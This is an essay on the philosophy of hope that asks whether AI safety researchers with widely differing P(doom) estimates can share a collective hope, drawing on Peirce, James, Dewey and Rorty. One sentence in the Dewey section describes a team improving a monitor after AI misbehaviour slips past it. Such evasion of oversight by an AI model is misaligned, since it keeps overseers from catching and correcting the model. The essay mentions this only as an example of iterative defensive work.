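# Social and collective hope in AI safety communities

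## Hope, optimism and credence

Collective hope is hope that arises from people acting together and that they regard as "ours". Philosophers in the pragmatist and democratic traditions have argued that a community can sustain such hope through its common effort, without predicting that the effort will succeed. People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe are a difficult test case for that idea, because many of them publicly estimate the chance of catastrophe and their estimates differ widely. Some put it at 5%, others at 25% or 95%. Can people with such different estimates share the same hope?

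In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), answers from 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%.

### What the percentages measure

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person assigns to a claim. It measures that person's confidence, so two people can have different credences given the same evidence without either having miscalculated. A consistent person who assigns a 25% probability to catastrophe assigns 75% to avoiding it.

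P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. There is no settled view of which outcomes count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation among those that people usually include, and notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. Each estimate combines one person's guesses about how soon powerful AI will come, how well governments will handle it, and how hard it is to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, which is known as the alignment problem.

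The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy workers, campaigners and forum writers who work to prevent AI catastrophe. It has no membership list, and its members dispute who speaks for it, so any account of what "the community" hopes must allow for differences among them. When the survey of summit attendees appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and calculation, one commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking in AI safety. Another listed groups with distinct outlooks: the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Pause AI campaigners, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study AI as a social and political problem, and a group around the company Anthropic that is more favorable to racing to build the technology.

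P(doom) estimates are also hard to compare, because people use the term to mean different things. Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people should drop the term, partly because it can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after someone builds a superintelligence, assuming someone does build one. One reply to King's post describes an imaginary conversation between Alice, whose P(doom) is 90%, and Bob, whose P(doom) is 5%. Both think humans will very likely lose control of their future, and neither much expects AI to kill everyone. Their estimates differ because Alice counts the loss of control as doom and Bob doesn't.

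The summit attendees all answered one question, about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count an outcome as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

The conditions in a question about risk matter as much as the definitions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience of a talk at Harvard how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development went on unimpeded. Somebody might answer 90%, but think there is only a 30% chance that development will go unimpeded and put the risk at 10% if it doesn't. Their overall credence is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 34%. That person could honestly report either 90% or 34%, depending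 on the question, and a careless reader could mistake the two answers for a disagreement between two people.

What a person hopes for when they hope to avoid doom depends on what they count as doom. Someone who counts only extinction is hoping for less than someone who also counts the loss of control. *Hope in political philosophy* (Blöser, Huber and Moellendorf, 2020) makes a similar point about climate change, that the hope that humanity will manage it is more modest than the hope that warming will stay within 1.5°C, and that circumstances can warrant one without warranting the other. So it's worth checking that people who put the probability of doom at 5% and at 95% have the same outcome in mind before asking whether they can share a hope.

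### The standard account of hope

Most philosophical work on hope starts from a two-part analysis with roots in Thomas Hobbes and earlier writers. In the version that Milona, in *Finding Hope*, sets out, a person hopes that P if and only if

1. the person desires that P, and
2. the person believes that P has a probability between 0 and 1.

Desire distinguishes hope from a mere opinion about what might happen, and possibility distinguishes it from a wish. Milona, for example, can wish to ride a magical dragon across the galaxy but can't hope to. Certainty also seems to rule out hope. In *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, Pettit (2004) describes a fan watching a replay of a match that the fan already knows the team won. The fan can savour the victory but can no longer hope for it.

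Not everyone accepts that hope requires uncertainty. In *The Focus Theory of Hope*, Chignell (2022) says that if somebody asked him whether he hopes the Pythagorean theorem will remain true today, he would say yes, even though he is certain it will. He thinks it would only be odd to announce this unprompted. This disagreement doesn't matter for people whose credences range from 5% to 95%, since none of them is certain.

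The standard account of hope sets no minimum probability between impossibility and certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) reports that nearly all parties accept that people can hope for extremely improbable things, such as a miraculous cure. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a P(doom) of 99% from the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy. On the standard account, someone with that estimate can still hope that doom will be avoided. Philosophers disagree about whether such a hope would be *reasonable*. Some think rational hope requires the outcome to have a decent degree of probability, while others require only that it be possible.

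### Hope without optimism

Optimism is the expectation that a good outcome is likely. Three hypothetical colleagues, Ines, Tomas and Ruth, agree on what counts as a catastrophe, and all badly want to avoid it. Ines puts its probability at 5%, Tomas at 25% and Ruth at 95%, so their credences in the good outcome are 95%, 75% and 5%. If optimism means thinking the good outcome more likely than not, Ines and Tomas are optimists and Ruth is a pessimist. But on the standard account, to hope for an outcome is to want it and think it possible but not certain, so all three hope to avoid catastrophe.

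Calling Tomas an optimist may seem surprising, since the word doesn't ordinarily describe someone who sees a one-in-four chance of losing everything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a looser sense, in which an optimist thinks an outcome is more likely than the evidence leads other people to think. By that standard, even Ruth would be an optimist among people who put the chance of losing everything at 99%.

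Critics of hope in politics often confuse it with optimism. Blöser and colleagues describe the complaint that hopeful people believe things are going their way, and so do too little or take foolish risks. This might be true of Ines, but not of Ruth, who has no such belief. Separating hope from optimism answers this charge of naivety, but it doesn't answer other complaints, such as that hope draws attention to distant possibilities and away from what needs doing now. That can happen even to a pessimist who daydreams about a 5% chance.

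In everyday speech, a "hope" can also mean something people fall back on when they have no plan. The word has this sense in the summit survey, which reports that attendees disagreed over whether automated alignment research, the plan of having AI systems do much of the work of aligning AI, is "a genuine strategy or merely a hope". Philosophers' use of the word doesn't imply the lack of a plan. A person with an excellent strategy still hopes it will work, so long as its success is uncertain.

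### Equal odds, different attitudes

In *The nature of hope* (2009), Ariel Meirav objected to the standard account, which treats hope as nothing more than desire plus a belief in possibility. Meirav argued that two people can match on both and still differ in hope. In one example, which Milona quotes at length, a man comes home delighted with a lottery ticket and shows it to his wife. She would like the money as much as he would, and they agree that the chance of winning is one in a hundred thousand. He is full of hope, but she is amused and has none. Their desire and credence are the same, so neither factor can explain the difference. Meirav concluded that the standard account mistakes some cases of despair for hope.

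A sceptic might suspect that the husband in the lottery example secretly wants the money more, or hasn't taken in the odds. The better-known case, which Meirav also uses, has higher stakes and concerns two prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Andy and Red both long to escape and think escape unlikely but possible, yet Andy hopes while Red despairs. Chignell illustrates the difference by having both men say the same sentence, with Andy stressing that escape is possible and Red stressing that the chance is one in a million.

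Later authors mostly add a third element to desire and possibility, usually a favourable way of seeing or treating the possibility. For Meirav, hopeful people regard whatever lies outside their control, such as nature, fate or other people, as being on their side. For Chignell, the hopeful person is disposed to dwell on the outcome as possible, whereas the despairing person dwells on how improbable or risky it is. Milona keeps the original two elements but requires that the belief in possibility act directly on the desire, so that the person behaves and pays attention as if the outcome might really happen. None of these proposals has won general agreement.

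On Pettit's account, people can hope without inflating their forecasts, which those who prize accurate forecasts may doubt. Pettit compares hope with precaution. Someone who has agreed a price of $100,000 with a builder does well to plan as if the bill will be $110,000, and can do so while still believing it will be $100,000. Similarly, people who hope, in Pettit's fuller sense, act as if a good outcome had a good chance, because acting on their actual low credence would make them lose heart. They still hold that low credence, but they don't base their daily decisions on it. Adrienne Martin, another philosopher of hope, objects that hopeful people don't usually describe themselves this way. They say that the chances, exactly as they are, are good enough to try. Her view doesn't require anyone to report a higher number either.

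Suppose Ruth and her colleague Sam both give catastrophe a 95% probability and want equally to avoid it. Ruth sees the remaining 5% as a reason to start another research proposal, while Sam sees the outcome as all but settled. They would give the same answers in a survey of their credences.

An observer might not be able to tell them apart by watching them work, either. Chignell points out that Red could follow Andy's digging month after month and still despair of getting out. Martin describes two cancer patients, Alan and Bess, who enter the same drug trial with less than a 1% chance of a cure. Bess enrols because it might cure her. Alan has some hope of a cure too, but he enrols to benefit others. By the same reasoning, Sam could keep coming to work out of duty or loyalty after losing all hope. This is an inference from the philosophers' cases, not a finding about AI researchers, but it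 is a reason to be wary of treating continued work as evidence of hope.

### What a member expects, what a member hopes, what the group hopes

The opening question combines three questions: what Ruth expects, what she hopes, and what Ruth, Ines and Tomas hope as a group. Her credence settles the first, since she thinks catastrophe is very probable. It settles very little about the second, beyond the fact that she hasn't ruled out the good outcome. The third can't be answered by adding up their separate hopes.

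Collective hope requires more than a suitable object. Blöser and colleagues observe that political hopes are communal at least in the sense that they concern everybody, and the hope that humanity survives AI certainly does. But one person living in isolation could have that hope, and fifty-nine people could each have it separately. Theirs would be parallel hope, in which many people have the same hope without any joint activity behind it. Similarly, the survey's median of 25% is the middle value of the attendees' individual answers, not something they believe or hope together.

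People do infer one of these things from another. They hear Ruth say 95% and conclude that she has given up, though Meirav's argument shows that the number alone can't establish that. Or a group publishes a hopeful statement, and outsiders assume that every signatory expects success. They can also confuse belonging with belief. King complains that people worried about AI now use a high P(doom) to signal that they are part of the crowd. Where that happens, the figure is no longer a reliable guide to what someone expects, and a newcomer with a low one may face pressure that has nothing to do with evidence.

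Still, expectations depend partly on common effort. Blöser and colleagues say that uncertainty in politics comes mainly from what other people will do. Ruth's 95% already reflects her guesses about whether laboratories will slow down, governments will cooperate, and colleagues like Ines and Tomas will keep working. Their persistence may not change her estimate much if she is gloomy mainly because she thinks alignment is technically out of reach. But if she is gloomy because she expects nobody to act, seeing them act is evidence that gives her a reason to revise it.

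## Meliorism in Peirce, James and Dewey

Pragmatism is a philosophical movement that began in the United States in the 1870s. Pragmatists explain what an idea means by asking what practical difference it makes. Three early pragmatists, Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, approached hope in the same way. James and Dewey defended meliorism, the view that effort can make the world better, though nothing guarantees that it will. Peirce argued that people can't reason well without hope. None of them wrote about AI, so applying their arguments to Ruth and her colleagues is an inference.

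### Why Peirce thought reasoning needs a community

In 1878 Peirce argued that nobody can reason well about uncertain things while caring only about their own fate. His argument starts from his definition of probability, under which calling an inference 90% probable means that inferences of that kind lead to the truth nine times in ten. The number describes a long series of inferences, since any single one is either right or wrong.

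Peirce imagined a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other has the reverse. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but Peirce's definition of probability doesn't explain why. There is no series of draws over which that choice would give better results, and having made it won't help him if he draws the one black card.

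One person makes a limited number of inferences in a lifetime, and their results might never match the probabilities. Living longer doesn't solve the problem, because a gambler who plays for long enough will lose everything, and Peirce thought the same was true of an insurance company, however careful its directors. The only solution he saw was for people to care about what happens in all such cases, including other people's. He wrote that "logic is rooted in the social principle," and he thought people's interests had to extend to an unlimited community of every being with whom they could ever exchange ideas.

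Peirce thought this required people only to recognise that such unselfishness is possible and to reason as an unselfish person would, not to be heroes themselves. His example of actual heroism is a soldier who runs to scale a wall, expecting to be shot but knowing that if the whole regiment rushes forward, it will take the fort.

Peirce needed hope because the community might not last. He saw no reason to think either that the human race will exist forever or that it won't, so he thought people were free to have a "calm and cheerful wish" that the community will outlast any date they could name. He considered this hope one of three sentiments that logic requires, along with an interest in the community and a recognition that this interest could come before all others.

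Peirce's hope resembles the hope that humanity survives AI, but his community includes any beings that can exchange ideas with humans. It might therefore continue without humans if AI systems qualified as members.

People who report a P(doom) can also reject the first step of Peirce's argument, because a credence can apply to an event that happens only once. On their view, the man with the cards should prefer the mostly red pack because he can be about 96% confident of drawing red from it, and this reason doesn't depend on a community.

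Peirce knew of this view, that a probability is a degree of belief, and thought it inadequate because a single number doesn't show how much evidence there is. Suppose someone draws beans from a bag to guess the colour of another bean in it. If they draw one white bean and one black, the odds look about even. If they draw a thousand and half are white, the odds still look even, but the second estimate deserves far more trust. Peirce concluded that people need two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it. P(doom) is only the first, so Ruth's 95% doesn't show whether her evidence is more like two beans or a thousand.

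### Hoping that a question has an answer

Peirce also thought that research depends on hope. Investigating a question is pointless unless it has an answer that somebody could find, but researchers often start without any evidence that it does. Needing an answer isn't evidence that one exists. Peirce remarked that he might need $500 in the bank to cover cheques he had written, but that the need had never affected his balance.

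Klemick argues in *Of Hopes and Hinges* that Peirce treated the existence of an answer as something to hope for, and that practical reasons can justify a hope when the evidence doesn't justify a belief. Peirce gives two examples of people who should act on such a hope without needing to believe that success is likely. A whist player with three cards left, who sees that the trick they need is winnable only if the other players hold certain cards, should play as if the others hold them. A general who must capture a position or see his country ruined should plan on the assumption that it can be captured.

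This hope covers only the question at hand. Peirce denied that scientists must suppose every question has an answer. By the same reasoning, an alignment researcher needs to hope that the problem they are working on has a solution, but doesn't have to assume that every alignment problem does.

Acting on a reasonable hope isn't always reasonable. Klemick imagines buying one of the ten tickets in a lottery with a $1 million prize. The buyer can reasonably hope to win, but would be foolish to put down a deposit on a mansion before the draw, because acting like a winner doesn't affect who wins. The general's actions do affect the outcome, since he won't capture the position without a plan. Klemick thinks the case for acting on a hope is stronger if the evidence doesn't count against success, and if success is extremely important.

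Even then, the assumption is only good for some purposes. Klemick points out that the whist player can use it to choose a card but shouldn't use it to decide whether to bet on the hand. An alignment researcher could likewise design experiments on the assumption that a method can be made to work, while telling a government that it probably can't.

### James's unguaranteed world

While Peirce was mainly concerned with what reasoning requires, James asked what people should think about the fate of the world. In "Pragmatism and Religion", the last lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907), he considered whether the world's "salvation" is possible, and let his audience interpret that word however they liked.

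James first distinguished bare possibility from grounded possibility. Something is a bare possibility if nothing prevents it, and a grounded one if some of the conditions that would produce it also exist. For example, a chicken is a grounded possibility when there is an actual egg and no skunks or boys are around to destroy it. A sitting hen would make the possibility better grounded.

James then defined optimism as the belief that the world's salvation is inevitable, and pessimism as the belief that it is impossible. Meliorism, which lies between them, is the belief that salvation is possible and becomes more probable as more of its conditions come to exist. These definitions of optimism and pessimism are much stricter than the ordinary ones. Neither Ines, at 5%, nor Ruth, at 95%, thinks the outcome is certain, so James could count both as meliorists.

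People's own efforts are among the conditions for realizing an ideal. James described people as "live champions and pledges" of their ideals, meaning that an ideal already meets some of its conditions when somebody is willing to work for it, much as the possible chicken already has its egg. The remaining conditions are that circumstances give people an opportunity to act and that they use it.

To show what accepting this view would involve, James asked his audience to imagine that the world's creator had made them an offer before creating it. The creator proposes a world whose salvation isn't certain and depends on each agent doing "its own 'level best'". The world would be dangerous, and would be "a social scheme of cooperative work genuinely to be done". The creator asks whether they would join, and whether they trust themselves and the other agents enough to face the risk. James thought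 that most people would accept, because the world on offer is just like the one they already live in.

Accepting the offer requires a great deal of trust. If success requires everyone's best effort, one person can ruin it. If each of a hundred people independently has a 99% chance of doing their part, the chance that all of them do it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most real projects can survive a few failures, but they can still face an assurance problem, in which each person will contribute only if they are sufficiently confident that enough others will. James illustrated this difficulty elsewhere with passengers on a train who could stop a few robbers if they trusted one another to resist.

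Accepting the offer doesn't guarantee safety. James was willing to accept "real losses and real losers", and he quoted an ancient Greek epigram in which a drowned sailor urges others to set sail, because many ships survived the storm that sank his. The epigram offers little consolation for extinction, which would leave no survivors. James also believed that higher powers were helping to save the world, so someone without religious belief can count on fewer allies than he did.

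James didn't claim to have proved that anyone should accept his imaginary offer. He admitted that some people would refuse, that everyone has moments of discouragement, and that faith, not logic, decides such questions in the end. The offer makes refusal look stranger than it is, because anyone who refuses would never exist. People who are already alive will share the world's fate whether or not they join the work.

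### Dewey's specific conditions

Dewey was less interested in the fate of the whole world than in particular problems. In lectures he published in 1920, he defined meliorism as the belief that the specific conditions of any moment, good or bad, "in any event may be bettered".

Dewey objected to pessimism because it condemns the world wholesale. Someone who thinks everything is bad has no reason to find out what causes a particular evil, or whether anyone could remedy it. He thought optimism had much the same effect, because if this is already the best possible world, there is nothing to improve. He noted that this belief comes easily to people who live in comfort and can make them callous towards those who don't. Meliorism encourages people to study what would improve a situation and what stands in the way. Dewey said that it "arouses confidence and a reasonable hopefulness as optimism does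 not".

Dewey's meliorism includes a method for acting on hope. He wanted people to treat a purpose as a working hypothesis, watch the consequences of acting on it, and use their mistakes to do better next time. An AI safety team works this way when it builds a monitor for AI systems, finds a kind of misbehaviour the monitor misses, and improves the monitor. But people can learn only from mistakes they survive, so the method suits the many smaller failures that might come before a catastrophe better than it suits the catastrophe itself.

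In *Dewey and Rorty*, Gall sharply contrasts Dewey, who hoped to solve each generation's problems, with James, who, Gall says, hoped for gradual progress toward perfection. Gall probably overstates the difference, since James's lecture accepts that some losses will never be made good. But Dewey did put more emphasis on how solving one problem creates others, so that no generation solves them all.

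Dewey also had a different explanation of why people hope. Gall reports that he thought they hope because they are living creatures, with natural endurance, curiosity and love of action, and not because reason has convinced them that success is certain or even probable. This may explain how Ruth keeps going despite her 95%, but it doesn't show that she is right to, since people can also be naturally inclined to persist with something useless. Dewey thought hope should come with humility about how much depends on "forces that go their way without our wish and plan".

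### Does effort make a difference?

Koopman (2006), in *Pragmatism as a Philosophy of Hope*, analyses meliorism as a combination of two beliefs. The first, which he calls pluralism, is that there is no one way the world has to be, so better futures are possible. The second, humanism, is that human effort helps to decide which possibilities come about. Together, they imply that people can create a better future by their own efforts. Koopman says that optimists and pessimists both reject this because they assume the outcome is inevitable, whether progress or decline.

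Koopman leaves Peirce out of his list of exemplary pragmatists because he thinks Peirce relied on something beyond humans to pull inquiry towards the truth. Peirce did once write to James that truth "creates its defenders and gives them strength". But he also said that nobody can be sure inquirers will ever settle a given question, which is why he thought they needed hope.

Koopman's humanism is only the claim that human energies decide the outcome "often enough", which could be true in general and false in a particular case. It also doesn't specify which humans. Engineers who race to build more powerful AI are making an effort too, so even if human effort decides what happens, the AI safety community's effort might not.

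A person's P(doom) doesn't show whether they think effort matters. Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 5% if the AI safety community keeps working and 1% if it stops. Ines thinks AI will probably be safe anyway, and puts the same two chances at 95% and 94.9%. Ruth is far more pessimistic than Ines, but she thinks the community's work has a much larger effect, four percentage points compared with 0.1. Sam, like Ruth, puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, but thinks the remaining 5% is pure luck and that nothing anyone does will change it. Sam can hope that humanity gets lucky, but this isn't a meliorist's hope, because Sam rejects Koopman's humanism while accepting his pluralism.

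Pragmatists have a reply to people who think the outcome is nearly settled. In *Grounds of Validity of the Laws of Logic* (1869), Peirce compared the human situation to a life-and-death struggle. A man too weak to win will lose whatever he does. His choices matter only if he is strong enough, so he can act rationally only by assuming that he might succeed. Peirce was defending the hope that the community's knowledge will keep growing, and he admitted there could be no evidence against the sudden annihilation of all living beings.

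But this argument works only if people give up nothing by fighting a losing battle. Ruth could spend ten years on alignment research that fails, when she could have spent those years with her family. A doomed general could surrender and save his soldiers' lives. Meliorism doesn't require Ruth to forecast success, but to decide whether to continue, she needs to know roughly how much her work could change the odds and what she would give up.

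The evidence against success matters too. Peirce described a hope that no known facts contradict, whereas Ruth thinks that the facts she knows point strongly towards catastrophe. Klemick says that enormous stakes and neutral evidence strengthen the case for acting on a hope, but Ruth has only the enormous stakes. Peirce's example of the soldier doesn't settle whether she should act on her hope either. The soldier's own prospects are poor, but his regiment will succeed if everyone charges, whereas Ruth thinks that her whole community will probably fail.

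Dewey's approach gives her another goal, reducing some of the harm that AI does in the meantime, and Sam could adopt it too. But this replaces the hope of avoiding catastrophe with a more modest one. If Sam is right that nobody can affect whether the catastrophe happens, a meliorist can offer no reason to try to prevent it, and can only ask how strong Sam's evidence is.

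## Rorty's social hope

Richard Rorty (1931–2007), an American philosopher who helped revive pragmatism in the late twentieth century, shared the meliorism of James and Dewey but gave evidence a smaller role. Dewey wanted hopeful people to study the conditions they were trying to change. Rorty thought that a community could hope for a better common future without any guarantee from knowledge, history or nature, and would do better to stop looking for one. He called this social hope. His essays on it are about democracy and poverty, mostly in the United States, so applying them to AI safety is an inference.

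### Hope in place of knowledge

Rorty's *Philosophy and Social Hope* (1999), a collection of his essays, has a part called "Hope in Place of Knowledge". Rorty's main target was a picture of knowledge in which the mind tries to represent reality accurately and philosophers certify that it has succeeded. He was not advising people to stop finding things out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty*, he saw modern theories of knowledge as attempts to justify both people's claims to know what is real and philosophy itself.

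Rorty preferred to think of beliefs as tools. On this view, asking whether a map matches reality in itself adds nothing to asking whether it gets travellers where they want to go. *Richard Rorty's Philosophy and Social Hope* (2026), a review by a reader grateful for the provocation, jokes that Rorty drives his car over common-sense assumptions rather than scrutinising them.

He also told people to worry less about whether their beliefs are well grounded and more about whether they have been imaginative enough to think of interesting alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* connects this advice to his view that people should stop looking to an external authority, such as God, Nature or Method, for hope.

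When Rorty advised replacing knowledge with hope, he may have meant only that people should give up on guarantees, or he may have meant that they should stop checking their hopes against the evidence. Kwiek (2003), in *Agents, Spectators, and Social Hope*, quotes him as saying that hope should replace "the sort of knowledge which philosophers have usually tried to attain". This supports the first, more modest reading, because engineers and economists try to attain a different sort. The idea that beliefs are tools also favours the modest reading, because the belief that a bridge will hold is a poor tool if the bridge collapses. But Rorty often wrote as though he meant more. Koopman, who admires him, calls the idea of replacing truth with hope ambiguous and possibly troubling, since other pragmatists wanted only to rethink what truth is.

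Rorty also believed that nobody could prove that his hopes were the right ones to have. *Limits of the Liberal Utopia* (Slack, 2014) quotes him as including among people's "ungroundable desires" the hope that suffering will diminish and that human beings will stop humiliating one another. Rorty meant that no argument from God, reason or human nature could compel someone indifferent to suffering to care about it. This applies only to wanting the outcome, and there can still be good or bad evidence that the outcome is possible.

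### From "I" to "we"

Immanuel Kant considered "What may I hope?" one of philosophy's basic questions. A posthumous collection of Rorty's political essays is called *What Can We Hope For?* The Nation's *Alasdair MacIntyre and Richard Rorty's Lifelong Argument* treats the change from "I" to "we" as significant, because solidarity was central to Rorty's politics.

Rorty needed solidarity because he thought that shared vocabularies and hopes hold a society together. He called the idea that shared philosophical beliefs do so "ludicrous". A critic in Partisan Review (1996) replied that Rorty should have asked where those vocabularies and hopes came from, since even atheists might trace theirs back to religion. Rorty could have accepted this, since he drew on the work of his grandfather, Walter Rauschenbusch, while rejecting his faith. Rauschenbusch was a theologian of the Social Gospel, a Christian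 movement for economic justice.

Rorty illustrated solidarity with a scene from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a destitute family camping beside a highway shares its food with a family that is even worse off. One family's "I have a little food" and the other's "I have none" add up to "We have a little food". Rorty took from Steinbeck the idea that there is social hope as long as people in trouble will sacrifice for people in worse trouble. He didn't think anyone could be argued into feeling this solidarity. As Kwiek explains, Rorty expected novels, films and journalism to do more to foster it than philosophy.

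A community also needs stories about itself. In *Achieving Our Country* (1998), Rorty wrote that people who want a nation to exert itself must tell "inspiring stories about episodes and figures in the nation's past" and also remind it of what it should be ashamed of. In his autobiographical essay *Trotsky and the Wild Orchids* (1992), he defended his country's promise despite what he called its "atrocities and vices".

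Rorty's "we" in these works is usually the American nation. He thought it was useless to look beyond the nation to a global political community. Kwiek objects that many people now feel loyal to a region or to the whole planet as well as to their country. This objection matters more when the hope is that humanity will survive AI, because no country can fulfil that hope for its own citizens alone. An AI safety community might use stories and solidarity to keep up its morale, but it would be hoping on behalf of billions of people who have never heard of it.

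### Two prophecies that failed

Rorty did consider a hope for all of humanity in *Failed Prophecies, Glorious Hopes*, a 1998 essay about the New Testament and the *Communist Manifesto*. He begins by treating both as predictions, the first of Christ's return and the second of the workers' overthrow of capitalism. Both claim superior knowledge of the forces that determine human history. Rorty thinks the predictions have so far been ridiculous failures, and that nobody should take the claims to knowledge seriously.

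Rorty then points out that both texts express the hope that people will some day treat the needs of all human beings with the consideration they now give to those they love. A failed prediction doesn't refute this hope, because someone can hope for justice without claiming that it will come. He therefore advises readers to "skip lightly past the predictions, and concentrate on the expressions of hope".

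Koopman reports that Rorty thought a "generous hope" could sustain itself without prophecy or claims to knowledge. Rorty therefore didn't want anyone to replace the failed prophecies with better ones. By the same reasoning, members of an AI safety group who promised to solve alignment by a certain date and missed it would have to give up the promise but could keep the hope behind it.

Rorty doesn't follow his own advice completely. He keeps one claim from the *Manifesto*, that history is the history of class struggle, provided this means that people who have money and power will always "lie, cheat and steal" to keep them for themselves and their descendants. This generalisation about the past is also a gloomy prediction. Reformers need it because it leads them to expect resistance.

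*Utopian Passions*, a hostile essay in First Things, also quotes Rorty saying that philosophical pragmatism is socially useful only when combined with "fairly concrete prophecies of a Utopian social future". By "prophecies" he probably meant detailed pictures of a future worth working for, which don't have to be forecasts. An architect's drawing of a hospital shows people what they could build, and it isn't mistaken if they never raise the money.

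### Agents and spectators

In *Achieving Our Country*, Rorty used the contrast between hope and knowledge to criticise the American left. Liberal Currents' *Lessons for the Left* explains that he distinguished between a reformist left, which he thought collapsed in the late 1960s during the conflict over the Vietnam War, and a cultural left that then came to dominate universities. He said that leftist intellectuals of the early twentieth century had been agents and most of their successors were spectators.

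Rorty accused the spectators of preferring knowledge to hope. He thought they explained the country's crimes with ever more abstract theories, which left them with nothing to propose. After reading the literary theorist Fredric Jameson, he complained, "you have views on practically everything except what needs to be done". He noticed that academics hadn't set up programmes in unemployed studies or trailer-park studies, and wanted them to ask more questions about money, such as whether Americans paid enough tax and how much of a welfare state the country could afford. He proposed that the left put a moratorium on theory and instead suggest changes to the laws of a real country, whose people were suffering in ways that governments could often prevent.

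The Marxists he had in mind also preferred knowledge, though they were far from detached. Rorty says that Marx claimed to know what was bound to happen, while Dewey denied such knowledge "in order to make room for pure, joyous hope". Dewey saw political events as experiments whose results nobody could predict.

Kwiek agrees with much of this but thinks that scholars are supposed to write theoretical books, and that Rorty should have criticised them only for pretending that the books are weapons in a political struggle. Kwiek also defends sociologists who take a long view of globalisation, which Rorty considered a grave threat to American workers. It's hard to see how reformers could respond to such a threat unless someone had a theory of how it works.

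A critic on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016) objects that Rorty treats judgement as an obstacle to hope, as though people should stop asking whether their country has done wrong. Rorty's remarks about shame suggest that he wanted people to judge the past and then act. But his mockery of disgusted spectators makes it easy to dismiss someone who has only delivered bad news.

In AI safety, whether someone is an agent or a spectator doesn't depend on their P(doom). Ruth, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 95%, is an agent when she writes another research proposal. A forum writer who puts it at 25%, spends years refining that figure, and has no opinion about what anyone should do is closer to a spectator.

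### The Dark Years

Rorty's forecasts were often bleak. *Fraternity Reigns* (Rorty, 1996), a *New York Times* article that he later reprinted as "Looking Backwards from the Year 2096", is written as an excerpt from an encyclopedia from the end of the twenty-first century. It describes how American democracy broke down during the "Dark Years" of 2014 to 2044. In this imagined history, the gap between rich and poor had been widening for decades, politicians pretended not to notice, and desperate people could buy automatic weapons cheaply. In 2014 a revolution left the cities in ruins and brought on a second Great Depression. The generals who then ran the country claimed to have saved it from chaos.

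In Rorty's "Looking Backwards from the Year 2096", a coalition of trade unions and churches overthrows an American dictatorship in 2044. By 2096, fraternity has replaced individual rights as the centre of American politics, and people can't understand how their great-grandparents could have let a chief executive earn twenty times as much as the lowest-paid employee. But the United States is now an "isolationist, unambitious, middle-grade nation" whose citizens know that they could lose their democracy again.

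Rorty didn't forecast this recovery. Richard Bernstein, writing in Public Seminar (2019), reports that in 1997 Rorty expected more dictatorships and called the recovery "just an optimistic scenario". Rorty also warned in *Achieving Our Country* that if hereditary classes continued to form, the world would come to resemble Orwell's *1984*, with a rich elite keeping everybody else busy with ethnic and religious hostility. In the same book, he predicted that something would crack and that voters would turn to a strongman. Readers rediscovered this passage after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, when, according to an essay in The Point, people were looking to several dead writers as soothsayers.

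Kwiek finds it very hard to reconcile this pessimism with Rorty's hopeful philosophy. The two conflict only if hope requires optimism, and on the standard account it doesn't. Rorty could expect dictatorship while still wanting fraternity and thinking it possible. He also hoped that describing what would happen if people did nothing would move them to act. The imaginary author says earlier Americans could easily have prevented the collapse by asking everyone, not only the poor, to make do with less.

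No armed revolution broke out in 2014, so the article is now partly a failed prophecy. *The Nature of Predictions* suggests that some predictions fall between religious prophecy and scientific forecasting, and discusses whether Rorty's do. It describes his attitude as a "deferred hope", since he predicted a future different from the one he wanted. This kind of hope suits some AI disasters, because people might recover from them as the Americans in the story recover from thirty years of misrule. It does not suit the worst ones, because P(doom) measures the chance of a permanent catastrophe.

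### Testing the argument

Rorty never numbered his premises, but the argument that runs through these works is roughly this:

1. Nothing that people could know about history, nature or reason would guarantee that their community's hopes will come true.
2. A hope isn't a prediction, so a failed prediction doesn't refute it.
3. People who share a hope work to improve things, whereas people who look for a theory of where history is heading tend to become spectators.
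4. Therefore, a community should base its hope on solidarity and shared stories, and stop looking for knowledge to support it.

Rorty's claim that there are no guarantees is the easiest to accept, but it is too weak to support his conclusion. An AI safety researcher who puts the chance of survival at 75% isn't claiming a guarantee. People can know a lot about the future without being certain of it, including which trends are making an outcome more likely. Slack complains that Rorty oversimplified Marx in this way, by treating an analysis of capitalism's tendencies as a claim to know the future.

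Failed predictions can count against a hope, even though hopes aren't predictions. Suppose campaigners announce every year for forty years that they will win next year, and lose every time. They can go on hoping, but their record is evidence that their methods don't work. If it showed that success was impossible, they could no longer hope for it.

Rorty's claim that looking for knowledge produces spectators is the weakest of the three. He supports it by comparing two generations of the American left, which differed in many other ways. Revolutionary Marxists thought they knew where history was going, and it didn't make them passive. The Wilson Quarterly's *Leftward Ho* adds the example of religious citizens who work every day to make their towns less cruel, and asks whether Rorty wants them to give up the faith that makes them agents. ZNetwork's *Society's Pliers* points out that activists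 regularly try to establish what happened, whether or not it suits their hopes.

Rorty's position has some merit. Slack quotes the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who disagrees with Rorty about nearly everything in politics, as saying that people who wait for history to bring change are making excuses for their own inactivity. A theory can also discourage people by implying that nothing they could do would help, but that doesn't show the theory is wrong.

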